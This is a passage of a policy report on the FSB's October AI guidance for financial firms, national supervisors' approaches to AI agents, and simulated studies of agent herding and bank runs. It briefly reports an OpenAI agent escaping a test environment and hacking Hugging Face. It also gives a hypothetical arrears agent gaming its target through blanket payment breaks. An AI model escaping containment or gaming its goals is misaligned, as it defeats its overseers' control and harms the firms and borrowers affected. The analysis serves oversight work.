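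Triggers also make closer oversight practical. Suppose the agent handles 600 messages a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every message would take 100 staff-hours a day. If the triggers select 8% of them, staff have 48 to review, which takes eight hours. The lender could double each review to 20 minutes, so that the reviewer can phone the borrower, and still use only 16 staff-hours a day.

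The lender chooses its own triggers, and since the guidance is voluntary, it could set them so high that they never fire. An auditor could spot this by reading the list, counting how often each trigger fired last year and asking about any that never did. The October wording therefore gives Stephen T something an examiner can check, while GFMA's members still decide what goes on the list.

### Records, transparency and suppliers

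The June draft already covered documentation in some detail. The FSB suggested that firms record each use case's approved and prohibited applications, assumptions, data sources, dependencies on other systems, and test results. For agents and generative AI, its additional suggestions included keeping a history of prompt changes and being able to restore an earlier configuration.

Prompt histories can save a lot of time. For example, someone at the lender might change the agent's instructions from "postpone payments where appropriate" to "postpone payments where possible", and the number of postponements might rise by 40% within a week. A dated record of the change would let staff find the cause in minutes and restore the old sentence, when they may otherwise spend days investigating the model or the borrowers.

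These records describe the agent in general, whereas Devin's proposal concerns particular decisions. If a borrower complains that the lender reported a default during an agreed payment break, the inventory can show that the agent was allowed to prepare such reports. But to settle the complaint, the lender needs to know what the agent read that day, which version of the model and instructions it was using, and who approved the report.

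The FSB's June draft partly covered this for agents by suggesting logs of the data and tools an agent uses and its reasoning at each decision. Devin's addition would also apply to other AI and would make the evidence a condition of relying on the system for material decisions. At 300 steps per message, the lender's agent would produce 180,000 log entries a day, many containing personal details about people in financial difficulty. Full records help borrowers who complain but also increase the amount of data a thief could steal, so the lender has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

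The FSB uses "transparency" for two relationships, and DIGIT does not specify which one the October additions address. One is between a firm and its customers. In June the FSB warned that people may be unable to challenge a decision if they don't know that AI played a part in it. For example, a borrower who receives a refusal signed "the arrears team" has no reason to suspect that software misread the request.

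The other relationship is between a firm and its suppliers. Suppose the lender rents its agent from a software company, which built it on a language model from a large AI developer. The developer replaces the model one weekend, and on Monday the agent starts treating "I can't pay until the 30th" as a refusal to pay. The lender has changed nothing, and its direct supplier may not have noticed the difference.

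The FSB's June advice for this situation relied heavily on contract terms that give firms access to information, rights to audit the supplier, and plans for continuing the service if something fails. The lender in the example would also want the developer to notify it of a new model, through the software company, early enough for the lender to rerun its own tests.

A small lender has little power to demand any of this. One partial answer in the June draft is the pooled audit, in which several firms share the cost of examining the same supplier. If 20 lenders rent the same agent, one thorough audit serves them all better than 20 superficial ones. Each lender still has to check how it has connected the agent to its own systems, because a pooled audit can't cover that.

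Firms can also ask for a "model card" or "system card", in which a developer describes an AI system's data, uses and limitations. Another option is a certificate under the standard ISO/IEC 42001, which involves an outside audit. The FSB acknowledged in June that such tools are generally not tailored to finance. A card may explain how the developer built an agent but not how a lender can install it safely. A certificate is evidence that the supplier manages its AI systematically, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent is suited to the lender's borrowers.

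### The "synthetic employees" proposal

The most noticeable deletion is the last item in a long list in the June draft. The FSB suggested that as firms used more agents, they could adapt their human resources controls and processes to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". In October, Reuters described this as a recommendation to treat AI as synthetic employees, which is a little broader than the original. The FSB was writing about agents and the controls a firm applies to its staff, and it did not propose any legal status for agents.

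The FSB did not say what such treatment would involve, but the way firms manage employees gives a fair idea. A new employee gets a name badge, a login, a job description and a manager, then goes through a probation period and regular reviews. When the employee changes departments, the firm removes access to the old systems, and when the employee leaves, it closes the account.

Each of those steps has a useful equivalent for an agent. If an agent has its own identity, staff can trace records of its actions to it. If its job is written down, they can judge its behaviour against set limits, and if it has a named manager, it is less likely to keep running after its project ends. Banks have also long divided duties between people so that nobody can commit fraud alone. For example, the clerk who adds a supplier to the books does not approve payments to that supplier. A bank that applied its staff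 rules to agents would have to ask whether one agent could do both.

Using the existing staff access process for agents is also practical, because banks already have the departments, forms and deadlines for it, and people know how to use them. A separate process for agents may take a year to build, and the agents will be at work in the meantime.

The comparison is imperfect because most employees follow the rules partly to avoid losing their jobs, reputations or liberty, and an agent has none of these to lose. A warning letter gives it no such reason to behave differently. The lender can change the agent's instructions, reduce its permissions or switch it off, but those are engineering decisions in which a human resources department has no special skill.

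Probation is also a poorer guide for agents than for people. A person who has handled 500 arrears cases sensibly will probably do the same with the next one, even if it is slightly unusual, but an agent with the same record may fail on a case that looks almost identical to the earlier ones to a human reader. An agent's good reviews, like a certificate, may also be out of date because the supplier has since replaced the model.

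Copies of one agent also differ from a team of employees because they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the lender introduces a new policy and any one employee has a 2% chance of misunderstanding it. In a team of 50, one person on average gets it wrong, and a colleague may well notice. If the lender instead runs 50 copies of an agent with the same model and instructions, the average is still one mistaken worker, but there is now roughly a 2% chance that all 50 apply the policy wrongly to every borrower.

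The label could also mislead the people who work alongside an agent. Staff who think of the agent as a colleague may assume it has a colleague's common sense and check its work less. Managers may be tempted to blame it when something goes wrong, although the FSB had insisted in the same list that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable.

In October the FSB removed the suggestion. It instead advised firms, according to The Express Tribune, to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. In daily work, this is the most important argument against the comparison. When a manager tells a new employee to reduce the number of accounts in arrears, the employee understands that the manager wants borrowers to recover. An agent with the same goal might offer every borrower a payment break. That would reduce the number at once, because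 an account with no payment due this month is not in arrears, but the borrowers would still owe at least as much.

Human debt collectors sometimes chase targets in silly ways too. But a manager can usually guess which tricks a person might try, and a person who tries one generally knows that the manager would object. With an agent, the manager has to state much more of what is normally left unsaid. For the arrears agent, the manager might set a goal based on how many borrowers are paying again six months later, cap the number of payment breaks, and test the agent on old cases to see which shortcuts it finds.

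The warning about how agents reason describes them better than the advice it replaced, "Treat the agent as an employee", but is less useful to managers. The earlier advice pointed them towards familiar controls, while the warning gives them no immediate action to take. The loss is small because the June draft separately listed the most useful of those controls, including individual identifiers, minimum permissions and limits on what an agent may do. A bank can still give each agent an owner, a written scope and a closing date without treating it as an employee.

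### The FSB's reasons and the Hugging Face incident

The FSB said it strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the June draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve, according to The Express Tribune.

Growing interest in agents is the most likely reason for the changes. Detailed advice on agents is a distraction in a guide for firms that hardly use them, but it becomes worth the space once many firms plan to use them. The feedback alone cannot explain the direction of the changes, since GFMA and Stephen T asked for different things. Nor can the FSB's view that agents carry distinct risks, because the June draft had already given those risks their own heading.

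In its report on the changes, Reuters said that a series of incidents had raised policymakers' concerns about AI systems getting around safeguards. It gave the example of an OpenAI agent that escaped a controlled testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Reuters did not include this incident among the reasons it attributed to the FSB.

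The incident could have had some influence on the final text, because it happened after the FSB had published its draft and less than three months before the final version, when officials were presumably revising the passages on agents. But news reports tend to connect a document with whatever has recently alarmed people. In June, for example, a Reuters report carried by GMA Network placed the draft among warnings that followed Anthropic's release of Mythos, the model with unusual hacking abilities.

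The incident also supports a somewhat different lesson from the one the FSB drew in October. Approval triggers are for deployed agents, whose owners have decided which actions need a person's consent. The OpenAI agent was in a test, and the barrier around it failed. A bank's closest equivalent to that test is the controlled environment that the FSB recommended in June for studying agents before they go live. That environment needs the same isolation from live systems and the internet as an insurer's tests.

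### The FSB chair's letters to the G20

Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors twice in the weeks before the final guidance. His letter of 31 August warned about frontier AI, and Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, reported this as a warning about cyber risks.

Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote again on 12 October, ahead of a G20 meeting in Bangkok and three days before the guidance came out. According to the FSB's announcement that day, he set out its work on AI and on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

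The August warning and the guidance deal with largely separate problems because, as the law firm Orrick (2026) pointed out in June, the FSB did not design the practices to address frontier models.

In June the FSB warned that advanced models shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. It suggested that firms consider using agents in their own cyber defences to find flaws, install updates and fight off attacks by other agents. A defensive agent is most useful when it acts within minutes, but it also needs deep access to the bank's systems. That access makes it the kind of higher-risk use for which the FSB wanted more intensive human oversight in October.

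A bank can reconcile the two by setting triggers according to how easily it could undo each action. One measure in the June draft is "virtual patching", in which a firm blocks attempts to exploit a flaw before repairing the flaw itself. Because staff can lift the block if it causes trouble, the bank might let its agent apply one overnight without asking anyone, but have it wait for an engineer before changing the software that runs customers' accounts. Even a temporary block can stop legitimate payments, so the bank would still want someone on call to remove it.

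## How national supervisors treat AI agents

The authorities that supervise a bank determine whether it has to follow any of the FSB's voluntary guidance. A legislature or regulator can write a recommended practice into binding rules. Examiners can also use the practice to judge whether a bank meets an existing duty, such as managing its risks soundly.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

An FSB text can become law, as happened in the EU with bankers' pay. In 2009 the FSB published standards calling for banks to hold back a large part of senior staff's bonuses for several years, and suggested 40% to 60%. In 2010 the EU set a minimum of 40% in a directive, which member states then had to turn into national law.

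The AI practices are harder to write into law than the FSB's pay rules, which include percentages that a legislator can copy into a statute. A phrase such as "appropriate and effective" human oversight is too open to copy in that way. The AI practices also lack the status of standards, which the FSB gave the pay rules.

Examiners can use the guidance without a new law. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's agent can approve loans, but the bank hasn't defined when the agent must ask a person first. The examiner can't accuse the bank of breaching the FSB's guidance, but can ask why the bank thinks its controls are adequate when the FSB recommends clear triggers and other banks have them. A good answer would be that the agent can lend no more than £500. If the bank has no answer, the missing triggers become evidence that it manages its risks badly.

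Two days after the June draft appeared, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that by October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. Neither report shows that examiners were working from the FSB's list.

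Since the June draft, no authority appears to have written the FSB's practices into its rules or announced that it judges firms by them. Singapore issued AI guidelines on 7 October, eight days before the FSB's final text, but it had proposed them in November 2025, well before the draft. Singapore probably had some influence on the FSB, because an official from its central bank led the FSB's work on AI.

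Skadden forecasts that the FSB's practices will influence supervision. The forecast is hard to test because national supervisors wrote the practices together, so their own rules would resemble the practices even if no supervisor had copied them.

### Singapore: guidelines for all AI, with more on agents to come

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) applies its AI risk management guidelines to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, which include agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear lines of accountability. It also expects firms to manage those risks from an AI system's design to its retirement, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable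 for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that a firm that uses a third party's agent remains accountable for it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management give firms time to prepare. The sections on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on controls over the AI life cycle and on staff and technical capability (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

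Digital Policy Alert describes these sections as "requirements" that enter into force, which overstates their legal status. A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence and pays no fine. But MAS may consider the departure when it assesses the firm's risk, and a riskier firm can expect closer supervision. MAS guidelines therefore work much as the FSB's practices would if an examiner used them, except that MAS has told firms in advance that it will check whether they follow the guidelines.

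MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what additional guidance on AI agents would be useful, Tan reports. Until then, firms can consult *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a white paper that MAS published in July with banks and fintechs. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework for letting agents carry out financial tasks safely. "Runtime" means while software is running, so the paper concerns checks on an agent's actions as they happen, whereas much of a conventional risk framework concerns approval before launch.

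MAS also promotes the technology it supervises. In November its chairman announced three national AI missions for finance, two of which were financing for small and medium-sized businesses and safe transactions by agents (Gan's keynote at the Singapore FinTech Festival). An agent that lends to small businesses would serve both missions. Promoting such agents may help MAS understand how they work, but it also gives MAS a reason to want them to succeed.

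### Australia: old duties and a specific warning

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined how a group of large firms used AI, and on 30 April 2026 it wrote to the whole industry about the weaknesses it found. APRA said when it released the letter that it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage. The binding duties are in its existing prudential standards, such as those on operational risk and information security, and the letter explains how APRA expects firms to apply those standards to AI.

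APRA (2026) found that firms' systems for managing identities and access had not adjusted to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents", and that many internal auditors lacked the skills to assess them. It expects firms to control autonomous workflows, keep an inventory of AI uses, and involve humans in high-risk decisions. Where AI supports a critical operation, the firm needs a credible way to continue without it.

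Two of APRA's criticisms go further than the FSB's June draft. APRA found that many firms relied on written policies and after-the-fact detection to keep staff from using unapproved AI tools, when they could have blocked them technically. It also thought that checking a sample of outputs, or checking at a single point in time, was poorly suited to AI whose behaviour changes. An Australian bank that copied the sample reviews in the FSB's hypothetical examples without adding continuous monitoring might not satisfy APRA.

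APRA said it would take stronger supervisory action against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity, and would pursue enforcement where appropriate. It used such powers in 2018, when it made Commonwealth Bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital after an inquiry into the bank's governance.

### The United States: left out of the guidance, included in the examination

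In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or treats customers wrongly because a model is faulty or misused. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2. The OCC, which supervises national banks, explains in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask banks for information on both instead.

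The exclusion has less legal effect than it seems to, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Supervisors can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* notes. "Unsafe or unsound" is a broad test in US banking law for conduct that exposes a bank to abnormal risk, and it covers reckless lending whether the bank lends through an agent or through its staff.

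The OCC (2026) has since published a supervisory framework for its examiners to evaluate how banks use "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to use that term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, suppliers, testing and audit, and includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers.

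Of the national documents since June, the OCC's is the closest to the FSB's practices in subject and vocabulary. But the shared terms were widely used before the FSB adopted them, so the overlap doesn't show that the OCC drew on the FSB's work.

State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks, although the four largest have national charters. In September the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. A small state bank may therefore face detailed questions about an AI agent even though the federal guidance on models does not cover agents.

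### Germany and the United Kingdom: general law applied to agents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has been binding on German banks since January 2025, covers AI agents without singling them out. It governs all of a bank's information technology risks and makes the bank's management body ultimately responsible for them. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, published guidance on applying DORA to AI in December 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a bank that disregards it must still comply with DORA.

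The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that depend on what an AI system is for. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. A bank that uses such a system must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

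British authorities have also relied mainly on rules they did not write for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out expectations on model risk in 2023, before many banks were using agents. These expectations cover AI models but apply only to banks allowed to calculate their capital needs with their own models.

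The UK's most distinctive tool is the Senior Managers Regime, which requires a bank to assign its main areas of business to named executives. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can take action against the executive responsible if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive in charge of lending would have to show what steps they took to prevent an AI agent from breaking a rule. Clear rules for when the agent needs approval, test results and a record of who set its limits would help, so following the FSB's practices could serve as a defence in the UK even though no British rule mentions them.

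### One lending agent in five countries

Suppose an international group owns a bank in each of these five countries and gives them all the same agent for small-business loans. The agent reads an applicant's accounts and bank statements and runs a credit-scoring model. It then approves or refuses loans of up to 50,000 in the local currency, without anyone reviewing individual decisions, and sends contracts to approved applicants.

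The FSB's June draft describes a midsize bank that used generative AI to draft the written part of its loan proposals, which cut the time for a first draft from more than a day to 15 minutes. But the tool extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy, according to Skadden's summary. If a file contained ten figures and errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). That bank's staff could correct the draft, but the group's agent would lend based on it. A newer model would probably do better, but each of the five banks would need evidence of how much better.

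In Singapore, the MAS guidelines clearly cover the agent, but if the bank launched it in January 2027, the expectations on oversight would take effect nine months later and those on life cycle controls 21 months later. The 2025 draft already included human oversight among the life cycle controls, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), so a sensible bank would introduce it before the expectations take effect.

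APRA's expectations, which already apply in Australia, include human involvement in "high-risk decisions". APRA's letter does not define the phrase, so the main uncertainty is whether a lending agent makes such decisions. One A$50,000 loan is trivial to a large bank, but the agent could make the same mistake in 10,000 of them, worth A$500 million in total. The bank would be safer treating the agent's lending policy as the high-risk decision and having people approve every change to it, as Commonwealth Bank's analysts approve fraud rules.

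The American guidance issued in April covers only part of the agent. It applies to the credit-scoring model, which counts as a "model" because it turns data into a quantitative estimate. It excludes the language model that reads the accounts, as well as simple rule-based software, such as a fixed rule that caps loans at $50,000. The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A validation team that followed it exactly could test the credit-scoring model thoroughly without noticing that the agent was giving it the wrong revenue figures. The OCC's framework is better suited to catching this error because it deals with the use of AI in credit decisions as a whole.

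In Germany, the rules that apply to the agent depend largely on whether the borrower is a natural person, which includes sole traders, or a limited company. If the bank lets the agent assess sole traders, the agent probably counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and EU data protection law gives a refused applicant the right to have a person review a fully automated decision. If the bank restricts the agent to companies, it probably avoids both sets of requirements, but DORA still applies.

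The British bank must also check the size of the loan. Consumer credit rules protect a sole trader who borrows up to £25,000 for business, but generally not one who borrows more. The same agent could therefore make both regulated and unregulated loans.

Suppose the agent counts transfers between an owner's accounts as income and approves 300 loans that the borrowers can't repay. The supervisors would start their inquiries with different people and have different powers.

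| Country | Who answers for the agent | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Board and senior management, even if a supplier built the agent | Rate the bank as riskier, and act on any breach of binding rules |
| Australia | Board and the executive accountable for the area | Demand more capital, give directions, or seek to penalise the bank or disqualify the executive |
| United States | Board and management | Criticise the bank, order changes or impose penalties |
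| Germany | Management board as a whole | Order changes, impose fines or, in serious cases, demand a manager's removal |
| United Kingdom | Named senior manager, as well as the bank | Fine the bank, and fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps |

Wrongful refusals would cause a different problem, especially in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business loans as well as consumer ones. When a bank refuses credit to a business with annual revenue of up to $1 million, it has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. If the agent's explanation doesn't match how it reached the decision, the bank may give false reasons without knowing it.

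Skadden suggests that multinational firms use the FSB's practices as a common baseline and adjust for local law. For this agent, the baseline would include an inventory entry, a named owner, tests on past applications and clear approval triggers, which would help in any of the five countries. It would not include local requirements, such as separating sole traders from companies at the German bank or checking for loans below £25,000 at the British one. Still, a group that builds one set of controls will probably use it everywhere, so the FSB's guidance could spread without any supervisor adopting it.

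### Rules for all technology or rules for agents

The best argument for technology-neutral rules is that the harm doesn't depend on the software. A bank that wrongly refuses a shop owner a loan does the same harm whether an agent, a clerk or an old scorecard made the mistake. A neutral duty to lend soundly also avoids the need to define an agent. If a rule applied only to agents, a bank could try to escape it by splitting its agent into a chatbot and a set of scripts. The American guidance divides the lending agent awkwardly because it draws a similar line between kinds of software.

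Neutral rules can also last, as the American guidance on models did for 15 years. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology was moving too quickly for any fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern them. Patrick Harker, a former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners already have tools they can use (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). He knows those tools well from that job, although former supervisors may also be inclined to trust them.

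APRA's findings are the strongest evidence against relying on existing rules alone. Its framework is technology-neutral, and most of the firms it examined knew that the existing standards applied to AI, but few had working controls for it. APRA found that firms tended to treat AI risk as "just another technology" and miss what was different about it. These were large firms with big compliance departments, so smaller ones have probably done no better.

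APRA's findings are limited because it published no counts, chose the firms itself, and had no comparison group working under AI-specific rules. Some of the gaps may exist because agents are so new, in which case firms would have had them under any rules. Still, the findings undermine the assumption that a bank will work out for itself how a general duty applies to an agent.

Some American officials want Congress to go further. State attorneys general warned Congress in September that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. A statute would give supervisors a firmer legal basis than guidance does, but it would be slow to pass and hard to amend when the technology changed.

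Supervisors are combining the two approaches. The law firm Clayton Utz observed that APRA's letter uses technology-agnostic language while "the substance is anything but" (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*). Singapore has guidelines for all AI and plans to consult on agents. The OCC has a general test of soundness and a method for ranking agents by risk. Combining the approaches makes sense because the binding duty can stay the same for decades while the supervisor can revise its advice on agents every year without waiting for a legislature.

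A few controls specific to agents may be durable enough to become binding rules. A rule that every agent must have its own login, a named owner and no permissions beyond its task would apply to almost any design, and an examiner could check it quickly. APRA's finding on access management suggests that even large firms would have to do some work to comply. A limit on how many loans an agent may approve before a person checks them would be much less suitable, because the right number depends on the model and the loans, and changes over time.

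Guardrails depend on supervisors being willing and able to object before something goes wrong. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The senator was concerned about AI-enabled risks in general, but lending agents illustrate the problem. A bad business loan may take a year to default, and during that year an examiner can point only to missing controls. If that isn't enough to justify criticism, the agent can keep approving loans until the losses appear.

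## Risks to the whole market from many automated systems

The guardrails in the FSB's guidance mostly work within individual firms. They can protect the whole market when trouble starts in one firm's software, as it did at the American broker Knight Capital in August 2012, but they protect it much less when agents at many firms make the same reasonable decision at the same time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

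Knight's software was not an AI agent. It was a router, an ordinary program that split share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what went wrong in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
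2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
3. On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.
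4. When trading began, customers' orders switched on the old code on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers had all the shares they wanted.
5. Staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short $3.15 billion more. It lost more than $460 million. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

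At the average rate of loss, shutting down the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, saving about $409 million. The real saving is uncertain because the positions did not build up evenly and Knight still had to sell them afterwards. Somebody also has to decide to use a kill switch. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where it came from, and Knight had no procedure for responding to such incidents.

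An automatic limit would have stopped the router almost at once. The account had a limit of $2 million, and the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, reaching $6.65 billion. But Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. It relied instead on a monitoring screen that showed positions without their limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

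The failure also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors traded at prices that its mistake had distorted. A working limit inside Knight would have protected them as well.

### When every agent obeys its limits

A sell-off can also build up without any malfunction. Suppose 20 funds each hold $1 billion of the same shares, and each uses an agent that may sell up to $50 million a day without approval. If every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, one agent selling its full allowance lowers the price by 0.5%, and all 20 doing so lower it by 10%.

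Suppose each of the 20 agents sells on one day in ten. If they decide independently, an average of two sell each day, and more than half sell on the same day about once in 1.4 million trading days. If all 20 run on the same model and read the same news, they may all sell on the same one day in ten. In both cases, each fund's own records show a sale about every ten days, always within the limit.

The fall can then cause more selling. If the agents treat a 10% drop as a reason to sell, they can each sell another $50 million the next day and together push the price down by about as much again. Human approval may not prevent this, because selling early in a fall is sensible for any single fund. Kill switches could make the fall worse if they shut down agents that would have bought.

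Markets can produce good prices even when individual traders are naive, because their mistakes partly cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the mistakes being independent. Agents that run on the same model or learned from similar data may make the same mistakes. An outage at a shared supplier can also stop many firms' agents at once.

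The FSB has found little evidence of generative AI trading on its own, so the 20 funds are ahead of current practice. Researchers therefore have to study the problem in simulated markets.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

Investors "herd" when they ignore their own information and copy others, which can inflate a bubble or deepen a crash. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models herd. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 professionals from financial institutions in London traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100.

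The traders take turns. Each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. The price starts at 50 and, in the main versions, rises after a purchase and falls after a sale. Hansen and Lee replaced the human traders with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

In one version of the game, a trader always does best by following the hint. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, a trader sometimes does better by copying the crowd, yet the models followed their hints 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. When the models ignored a hint in favour of a fixed action, they traded against the crowd.

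These results ease the concern that agents will copy each other more than the concern that they will reason alike. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from the hint alone, at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one. An agent that reasons this way will sell whenever the price is above 70, even if its hint is good. Twenty funds with such agents could therefore all sell at the same price without any agent copying another.

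Hansen and Lee also tested the models with red for a good hint and green for a bad one, the reverse of the usual meaning in Western markets. Although the instructions explained the colours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad hints and selling on good ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. In a market where firms used both models, one model's trades would partly counter the other's mistakes. If every firm had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would all have traded in the wrong direction.

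The models' independence also depended on their instructions. In the version of the game where copying is sometimes profitable, the models never herded until Hansen and Lee told them when herding was profitable. They then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A fund that tunes its agent for profit could remove the independence that made the models look safe.

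All four models date from early 2025 or before, and each round of the game had only eight trades. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they could still all make the same ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents move together more closely under stress, although that is when moving together would do the most damage.

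### Runs and bubbles in simulated markets

Agents can also cause a collective failure by protecting themselves. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all played by the same language model. In each of 12 rounds, a depositor could stay or withdraw. The bank paid withdrawals first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakened it for those who stayed. The depositors could see the bank's finances from the previous round but could not talk to each other.

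The bank would have survived if enough depositors had stayed, and nobody instructed the agents to cause trouble. It still failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%) that Fu and his co-authors carried out with seven models. The bank failed every time with four of the models. In a similar game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a company, and the company defaulted in 83% of runs.

The failure rates don't predict how often real banks would collapse. The researchers chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail, and the way they recorded decisions may have increased withdrawals. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to decide at random whether it withdrew. An agent that gave a probability of 5% in every round would have about a 46% chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds (1 − 0.95¹²).

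Failures fell to 26%, or nine of 35 runs, when depositors could form a coalition whose members agreed not to withdraw without notice. This drop is more informative than the original failure rate because the bank and the method stayed the same. Members could see how much money the others had committed, which gave them a reason to stay. The coalitions worked when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals began to prompt more withdrawals. A bank or fund can't create this protection by setting limits on its own agent, because the protection depends on an agreement with others.

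Agents that share a model do not always act alike. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. The fund had to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out $1, so withdrawals hurt the investors who remained. The researchers gave 30 copies of the language model DeepSeek R1 identical instructions. All 30 withdrew when the fund's prospects were clearly poor, and all stayed when prospects were clearly good. When prospects were less clear and the best choice depended on what others did, some copies stayed, expecting the rest to do the same, and others withdrew in case the rest did.

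In one such case, staying was the better choice unless at least 27 of the other 29 investors withdrew. Disagreement makes a complete run less likely there, but it also means that a supervisor who knew every fund used the same model still couldn't predict how many would sell.

Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a simpler method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running score for each. When the fund could default, these programs withdrew too often, even when staying was better regardless of what the others did. A default lowered the score for staying, so a program stayed less often and had fewer chances to learn that staying usually paid off. All 30 programs learned to be too cautious from the same kind of experience.

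Using different models is an obvious way to reduce shared mistakes, but it does not guarantee a stable market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in markets of six agents over 50 periods. Each agent forecast the price of an asset and earned more for accurate forecasts. The forecasts themselves set the price:

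price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

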